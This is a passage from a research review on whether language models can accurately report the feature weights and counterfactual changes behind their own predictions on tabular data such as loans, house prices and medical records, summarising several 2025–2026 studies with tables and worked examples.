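AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on records from the US lending platform LendingClub. Each model used 21 features to estimate the probability that a borrower would repay in full. The researchers calculated SHAP values for 250 loans and asked each model whether a feature had a positive, negative or neutral effect. They discuss whether the answers matched the SHAP values for only two features. All three models correctly reported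 that a worse risk rating lowered their estimates. All three also said that a higher debt-to-income ratio lowered them, but Gemma's SHAP values showed the opposite at high ratios.

Five matches out of six are weak evidence of self-knowledge, because any lender would expect the same directions. A higher interest rate lowered the estimated chance of repayment in all three language models but raised it in LightGBM. "High interest means a risky borrower" would therefore be a faithful explanation for the language models but not for LightGBM, although it sounds sensible for both.

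AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, made the comparison for every numerical feature in three tables, which covered the bankruptcy of 7,027 Polish companies, the repayment of 79,206 loans, and whether 23,001 finance employees in Hong Kong would lose their licence within a month. They again used 250 rows per table, and classed a feature's effect as positive if the correlation between its values and its SHAP values was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral in between. The table shows how many of the models' answers matched when the models also had to give a brief reason and, in the last column, when they didn't.

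| Model | Bankruptcy (20 features) | Loans (12) | Licences (15) | All 47 | All 47, no reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 13 | 8 | 6 | 27 (57%) | 23 (49%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 7 | 8 | 21 (45%) | 21 (45%) |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 7 | 5 | 16 (34%) | 14 (30%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 | 3 | 5 | 14 (30%) | 11 (23%) |

Random guessing among three answers would match a third of the time. Only Gemma clearly beat that rate, though a model that always named the most common direction might also beat it.

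The low scores have several possible causes besides poor self-knowledge. The prompt asked what impact the feature would have "on the classification task", not on the model's own estimate, so a model could correctly describe the real world and still get no credit. "Positive" is also confusing when the positive class is bankruptcy, because a high profit is good for the company but should lower the estimate. These small models also predicted poorly, with an average AUROC of only 0.526 for Llama and 0.551 for Qwen. If a model's estimates hardly depend on the features in any systematic way, it has little to report.

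The study also shows how misleading another model's SHAP values can be. The language models and LightGBM agreed on the direction of effect for only 55% to 60% of features, depending on the table, and their feature rankings were barely correlated. A language model that named LightGBM's most important features would have described its own estimates badly. GPT-4o-mini may be more like LightGBM on house prices than these models were on loans, but Geerts and colleagues' comparison can't show whether it is.

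Larger models also have trouble judging how much each feature counted. Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, tested nine models, including GPT and Gemini models, on 15 classification tables. They compared each model's ranking of the features with the effect of leaving features out, and found frequent mismatches, even for models that predicted accurately.

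### Stable choices, partial reports

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) used newer models and simpler data. It tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each option had four attributes, such as efficacy and safety, rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on every attribute. In the same reply as its choice, the model said which attribute had mattered most.

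For each model and theme, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 problems:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is A's lead over B on attribute $f$, in levels, and $\beta_f$ is the weight of that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety a weight of 0.9, and A is one level better on efficacy but two levels worse on safety. If the options are equal on all other attributes and $\beta_0$ is zero, efficacy contributes +1.2 and safety −1.8. The sum is −0.6, so the probability of choosing A is 35%. The regression therefore predicts B, mainly because of safety.

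On 100 new problems per theme, the regression predicted 80.4% of the choices, so the models followed a fairly stable pattern. But the attribute they named matched the regression's in only 61.0% of cases.

Part of this gap comes from how Freedman and Toni count matches. They identify the main reason for the choice that the regression predicts, even when the model chose the other option. If the regression predicts B because of safety and the model chooses A because of efficacy, the two can't match. Assuming the models always name an attribute that favours their choice, the highest possible score is 80.4%, and the models matched in about three quarters of the cases where a match was possible. But a model could often match by naming any attribute on which its chosen option is better, since there are at most three.

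Near-ties between attributes explain another part of the mismatch. Freedman and Toni also identified the attribute that contributed most to the model's actual choice. The model named a different attribute as its main reason in 42.0% of cases in the quarter where the top two attributes' contributions were closest, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where the leading attribute was clearest.

When the regression and the model's own account differed, the researchers tested both by removing attributes from the problem. In 314 such cases, removing the attribute identified by the regression changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. The regression was therefore the better guide, although the named attribute often mattered too. The models also weren't naming attributes at random, since when one attribute was the symmetry of the packaging or the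 thickness of the label's border, they named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

Asking the models to score each attribute instead didn't help. In a separate chat, they rated how decisive each attribute was from 0 to 1, and the highest-scoring attribute matched the regression in 61.3% of cases. The scores were more consistent than the direct answers across repeated and reordered prompts, so more consistent self-reports aren't necessarily more faithful.

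### Weights that common sense can't supply

In all these studies, a model can give a good answer without knowing anything about itself. Most people care about a drug's efficacy, so a model that says it gives efficacy a lot of weight will often be right. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *Self-Interpretability*, and their results are the strongest evidence that models can report how much weight they give each feature.

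The researchers invented 100 kinds of choice and assigned each to a character. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each kind of choice differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, then used the weights to work out which option the character would prefer. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without including the weights in the training data.

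The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used a logistic regression to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimated weights correlated with the random weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate chats, the models reported how heavily they would weigh each attribute, without making a choice. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), which also used random weights, separates choices from reports in the same way.

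Common sense doesn't help a model guess these weights, because each one is random and as likely to be negative as positive. A guess that Macbeth would like high ceilings, for example, would get the direction right only half the time. Over all 500 weights, such guesses should have a correlation of about zero with the true weights. Plunkett and colleagues checked this by asking the original models, without the fine-tuning, for their weights. Those answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only .10 and −.01.

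| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's reports, random weights | .10 | −.01 |
| Fine-tuned model's reports, random weights | .54 | .50 |
| The same after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| Native weights, before training on accurate reports | .46 | .40 |
| Native weights, after training on accurate reports | .71 | .70 |

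For the third row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights of 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. Each character had its own random weights, so the models couldn't answer correctly just by repeating reports they had seen in training.

A correlation of .54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and .74 means about 55%, so a report about a single attribute can still be far off. The true match may be somewhat better, because the weights in use are estimated from only 50 choices per character, and estimation errors lower the correlation. Plunkett and colleagues cite .80 as the highest correlation found in people.

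The last two rows concern 100 new characters for whom the models had no special training, so the weights came from the models' own ideas about what each character would like. The improvement suggests that the training did more than teach the models to report random weights. But native weights aren't random, so common sense can again help the models guess them. The training may also have taught the models to use the scale better, for example by giving more negative numbers. Asking a different model to guess the same weights would show how much of the .71 requires self-knowledge.

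### Does an accurate report require introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, but they don't accept it as proof of introspection. They require an introspective report to depend on internal states, not just on what the input reveals, and to come from a representation of the model's own processing. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal value passes a threshold could be accurate without meeting the second requirement.

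Singh and colleagues first re-examined tests in which a model predicts labels that researchers have derived from its activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the models could have succeeded without access to their internal states. The team then added cases to an experiment in which models detect that someone has inserted a concept into their activations. In the new cases, the prompt merely told the model to be obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an insertion in these cases too, so they may only have detected that something was unusual.

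The random weights largely meet the first condition, since nothing in the prompt reveals them. But an outsider can estimate the weights by observing enough of the model's choices, as Plunkett and colleagues did, so the model's access is privileged only compared with that of someone who sees a single chat.

It is unclear whether the second condition is met. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may have stored something like the fact "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model later retrieves without examining how it chooses. They also measured stable tendencies over many choices, and Singh and colleagues point out that such tendencies are not the computation behind any one answer.

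This last objection matters to someone pricing a house. In the example with four houses, a model's report that each year of age takes off 1,500 euros is right on average but wrong for both the small house, where the deduction was 1,000 euros a year, and the large one, where it was 2,000. The user may not care whether the model examined its own computation or retrieved a stored fact, as long as the report matches the model's estimates. The difference becomes important when the estimates depend on ten examples in the prompt, because the model can't have stored a fact during training about the weights those examples produce.

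Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) do test single answers in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether the original model's answer would change without the hint, and to what. The copy was completely right in 83.4% of cases, up from 8.9% before training. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same task, reached only 58.1%. A model evidently has an advantage in explaining its own answers, although the copy may just work out what it would answer without the hint. Singh and colleagues would not count that as introspection either, but a user would still learn correctly whether one part of the input mattered. Nobody seems to have trained a model in this way to explain estimates from tables.

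### From choices to prices

Choosing correctly between two options requires only the right relative weights, while a numerical estimate also requires the right scale. Suppose one model adds 2,000 euros per square metre and deducts 1,000 per year of age, while another uses 4,000 and 2,000. If each always picks the house to which it assigns the higher price, they will make the same choice between any two houses, but their prices will be very different. The constant in the price formula doesn't affect the choice. A model's report can therefore give the right relative weights, as in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, without showing how many euros a feature added.

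Numerical answers may also be harder to summarise with one set of weights. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had language models state how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two such amounts should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. The answers were so inconsistent with this that no single formula for each item's value could reproduce them. If the same is true of house prices, the weights behind a model's price estimates may differ from those behind its answer to "how much more is this house worth than that one?".

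No published study seems to have tested whether a language model can report the feature weights behind its own numerical estimates from a table. Geerts and colleagues had such estimates but used another model's weights. AlMarri and colleagues studied probabilities of yes-or-no outcomes, and Li, Xu and Li leave regression to future work.

Plunkett and colleagues' design could easily be adapted to prices. Researchers could invent 100 towns, draw random values for a square metre, a bedroom and a year of age in each, and fine-tune a model on houses with the resulting prices. For each town, they would then regress the model's estimates for new houses on the features and ask it, in separate chats, how many euros each feature adds. Testing the regressions on further houses would show whether one set of weights per town describes the estimates. If it doesn't, no list of weights would be correct,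 whatever the model reported.

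## Can a model say what change in the inputs would change its answer?

Feature weights describe a model's estimates in general, but a user may want to know about one row. A home seller could ask what would have to be different for the model to price the house above $1.5 million. If the model replies that the house would need 4,000 square feet instead of 3,000, it has given a counterfactual, a changed input that would supposedly change its answer.

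Anyone can test this kind of self-explanation by entering the changed row in a new conversation and checking the answer. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals. It also doesn't require the house's actual value, because the explanation is only about the model's own answers.

The changed input has to be tested in a new conversation because the earlier exchange can influence the model's answer. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested changed inputs with and without that exchange. On school mathematics problems and census records, the models gave the answer they had predicted more often when their original answer and the request for a change were still in the conversation. In some other combinations of model and task, they gave it less often.

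### Validity and distance

A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's answer as predicted. Validity alone is too easy to achieve, since replacing a cottage with a mansion will almost certainly raise the predicted price. A useful counterfactual must also be minimal, because it shows where the model's answer switches only if it changes the row no more than necessary.

Measuring this requires a distance between two rows. Gower's distance takes the change in each feature as a share of that feature's range and averages these shares over all $p$ features:

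$$d(z,z')=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k-z'_k|}{\max(z_k)-\min(z_k)}$$

If one of four numerical features changes by 10% of its range and the others stay the same, the distance is 0.1/4, or 0.025. The largest possible distance is 1, when every feature moves from one end of its range to the other.

The excess distance is the distance to the proposed row minus the distance to the nearest row that would have changed the answer. Suppose areas range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, bedrooms from one to five, and bathrooms and floors from one to four. A model predicts a price below $1.5 million for a house with 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and one floor. The nearest row with the opposite answer is the same house with 4,000 square feet.

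| Proposed change | Model's new answer | Distance | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 square feet | Below | 0.013 | Invalid |
| 4,000 square feet | Above | 0.026 | 0 |
| Every feature at its maximum | Above | 0.726 | 0.700 |

### Small changes fail and large ones overshoot

To calculate the excess distance, researchers must know how the model answers every possible row. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) therefore built three small tables that contain every combination of their feature values. The first has 1,920 combinations of age and education, and the model predicts whether the person earns more than 50,000 dollars. The second has 1,600 houses, with the ranges and price limit used above. The third has 1,936 patients, described by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and the model predicts whether they have heart disease.

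Seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3 70B, classified every row. They then had to revise each row so that their answer would have been the other one. In a separate continuation of the conversation, the prompt asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to calculate Gower's distance. These are averages over the seven models:

| Request | Measure | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
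|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any revision | Validity | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Any revision | Excess distance | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Smallest revision | Validity | 36% | 20% | 27% |
| Smallest revision | Excess distance | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

When the prompt allowed any change to the inputs, the models' changes nearly always flipped the answer but were far larger than necessary. When asked for a house above 1.5 million dollars, o3 returned the largest house in the table in 46% of cases. This doesn't help a seller, who could already guess that the largest house is expensive. o3 did follow the prompt, which hadn't asked for a small change, but users get this kind of explanation by default.

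When the prompt asked for the smallest revision, the models usually changed the inputs too little to change their answer. Validity on the income table fell from 97% to 36%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest validity on that table, at 67%, and o3 had the highest on house prices, at 40%. The small excess distances in the last row cover only the revisions that worked, and a tiny change works mainly when the original input was already close to the point where the answer changes.

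A near miss counts as invalid, as "3,500 square feet" does in the example above, although it is one step short of the right answer. Mayne and colleagues did not measure how close the invalid revisions came to being valid, so some of them may still have been roughly informative.

### Is there a stable boundary to find?

The task would be impossible if a model's answers near the boundary were random. Mayne and colleagues checked this with Llama 3.3 70B on the income table by having o3 write 50 versions of the question and collecting Llama's answers to each at a temperature of 1. The answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the revisions that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 versions, so an unstable boundary can explain only a small part of the failures. But they tested only one model, on the table with two features, and the boundary may be less stable with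 four.

The models may also fail because they can't work out which row is nearest. Given a house and four others, o3 picked the nearest every time and the two DeepSeek-R1 models almost every time. The remaining models were right 58% to 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Poor arithmetic may have contributed to the weaker models' failures, but it doesn't explain o3's. Changing the temperature, the distance measure or the wording of the request made little difference.

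Mayne and colleagues concluded that the models lack self-prediction, the ability to predict their own answers for a changed row. They read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning texts on house prices. The model compared distances competently but relied on general statements, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, and never predicted its own answer. The researchers then gave it a six-step plan that required it to do so for at least five candidate rows. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the self-predictions were often wrong.

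They leave open whether this is a fundamental limit. Ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation, so they suggest new training objectives are probably needed. This explanation is less certain than the failure, because it rests on a single model whose written reasoning may not match its computation.

All seven models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results, but *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found a strong one for text. In that study, ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models edited film reviews and pairs of sentences, and the share of successful flips rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Replacing a few emotional words is often enough to flip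 the answer for a film review, whereas in a table the model has to find a particular number. Larger models may be better at editing the review without being better at finding the number.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the reasons for their answer before editing the text. This made the edits smaller. They were more plausible as explanations, since they overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important, but less faithful, since they flipped the answer less often.

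### Explanations that help others predict the model

The more favourable evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which was published five months after the study of decision boundaries and has Harry Mayne as joint first author. It measures how well an observer can predict a model's answers to changed inputs, which is called simulatability. Five language models served as observers. Each saw a question, the tested model's answer and a changed question, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

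The 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven datasets. Six are tables on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income and bank marketing. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Every question has two possible answers. For the six tables, the changed question was another real row that differed from the original in at most two features.

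The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the observers' accuracy with or without the explanation. For Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%. The explanations therefore removed 10.8 of the 29.6 percentage points of error, a gain of 36.5%. This was the highest gain among the 18 models tested, and the lowest was 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B.

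Most of this gain doesn't require self-knowledge. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. For the strongest models in each of five families, their own explanations removed 30.2% to 35.9% of the error on average, compared with 28.0% to 33.2% for the borrowed ones. A borrowed explanation was about nine tenths as useful. The difference was small but statistically clear in every family, so the models' own explanations seem to contain some information that the borrowed ones lack.

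Explanations help weak observers most. They raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as an observer by 11.9 points but GPT-5 mini's by only 5.2, because GPT-5 mini already predicted well without them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports the same pattern with yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, and they also helped human participants.

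The explanations helped on average, but some were harmful. For the ten models with published figures, all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation in 5.8% to 15.1% of the predictions. On the moral dilemmas, explanations from several small models made the observers less accurate overall.

### How both results can be true

An explanation can let an observer predict most of a model's answers and still put the threshold in the wrong place. In the house example, the answer switches at 4,000 square feet, but the model's explanation gives 3,500. The counterfactual is therefore invalid, and the explanation fails the first test completely. On the second test it is 95% accurate, because an observer who takes it to mean "above 1.5 million at 3,500 square feet or more" will predict the model's answer correctly for 19 of the 20 possible areas, all except 3,500 itself.

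The tasks in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also rarely depended on an exact threshold. The paper sorted numerical features into groups, so a patient was "between 40 and 50 years old" with "normal cholesterol". An explanation that cites high cholesterol helps an observer predict the model's answer for a patient with normal cholesterol, even if the model couldn't say at which value its answer would change. Requests for the smallest revision that would change the answer test whether the model can identify that value.

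In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models to judge whether a given edit to a chat prompt would change their own behaviour. Both improved considerably, even on kinds of prompts not in the training data. However, the test was similarly restricted. It included only edits that changed how often a behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points or by at most 15, which leaves out the borderline changes that matter most for finding a threshold. In a comparison of two small models, each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own after the same training, so the skill need not come from self-knowledge.

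*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour taught them to predict it but also changed it. Their predictions could therefore describe how they answered before the training rather than how they answer now.

### From yes or no to a number

A numerical estimate has no natural threshold at which it counts as meaningfully different. *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models* (Spooner, Long and colleagues, 2021) points out that an arbitrarily small change in the input can change a regression model's output, so a counterfactual that only produces a different number explains nothing. One solution is to require the estimate to leave a band around the original value, as *ComplAI* (2022) does. *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023) instead names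 a target value and accepts any estimate within a set tolerance of it.

For a house that the model puts at 290,000 euros, the user could ask for the smallest change that would raise the estimate to 320,000. Suppose the model proposes ten more square metres, and the changed row gets an estimate of 305,000 in a new conversation. With a tolerance of 5,000 euros, the counterfactual is invalid. But the user can also calculate how much of the promised change occurred:

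$$\text{share achieved}=\frac{\text{new estimate}-\text{original estimate}}{\text{target}-\text{original estimate}}=\frac{305-290}{320-290}=0.5$$

The proposed change was too small if the share is below 1 and too large if it is above 1. If the model had proposed a home that it then estimated at 590,000 euros, the share would be 10. Using the share avoids counting a near miss as a complete failure.

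Random variation between runs limits how small a change such a test can detect. If identical prompts give estimates with a standard deviation of 5,000 euros, the difference between two single estimates has a standard deviation of about 7,100 (5,000 × √2). A rise of 30,000 euros would be easy to distinguish from this variation, but a rise of 5,000 would not. Averaging several runs for each row and keeping the layout fixed make smaller changes easier to detect.

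The choice of target can also matter. If the model answers only in steps of 10,000 euros, a slightly higher target may require a much larger house. Spooner and colleagues describe this sensitivity as a general problem with thresholds, which is a reason to test several targets for each house.

Checking whether a proposed change is the smallest possible takes more work. The linear formula from the first section adds 2,000 euros per square metre, so raising the estimate by 30,000 euros takes 15 more square metres. A language model provides no such formula, and testing every combination of four features can take well over a thousand prompts. For a single feature, the user can find the smallest change without the model's explanation by repeatedly halving the range. If the estimate rises steadily with area, about seven prompts are enough to find the right value among 80 possible areas.

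The mathematics problems that Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used are the closest existing test with numerical answers. The models had to rewrite a problem so that their answer would become a given whole number, and most models succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases. In one example, the target was 25. The correct answer to Llama 3.1 70B's rewritten problem was 22, but Llama answered 26, so a tolerance of one would have made the counterfactual valid. It would have been valid only by luck, because the errors in the rewriting and the calculation partly cancelled out. Predicting house prices doesn't require an exact calculation in the same way, so the low success rate may not apply there.

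Simulatability is easier to adapt. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to guess what price a linear regression would predict for apartments in New York, and measured how far each guess was from the model's prediction. Observers could similarly guess a language model's estimates for houses whose inputs have been changed, with and without its explanation. If the average gap were 40,000 euros without the explanation and 30,000 with it, the explanation would have reduced the observers' error by a quarter.

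In that experiment, people guessed the model's predictions best when they could see its formula and it had only two features. But those who saw the formula were less likely to correct the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, possibly because the extra detail distracted them. So an explanation that makes a model's estimates easier to predict may not help a user notice when an estimate is wrong.
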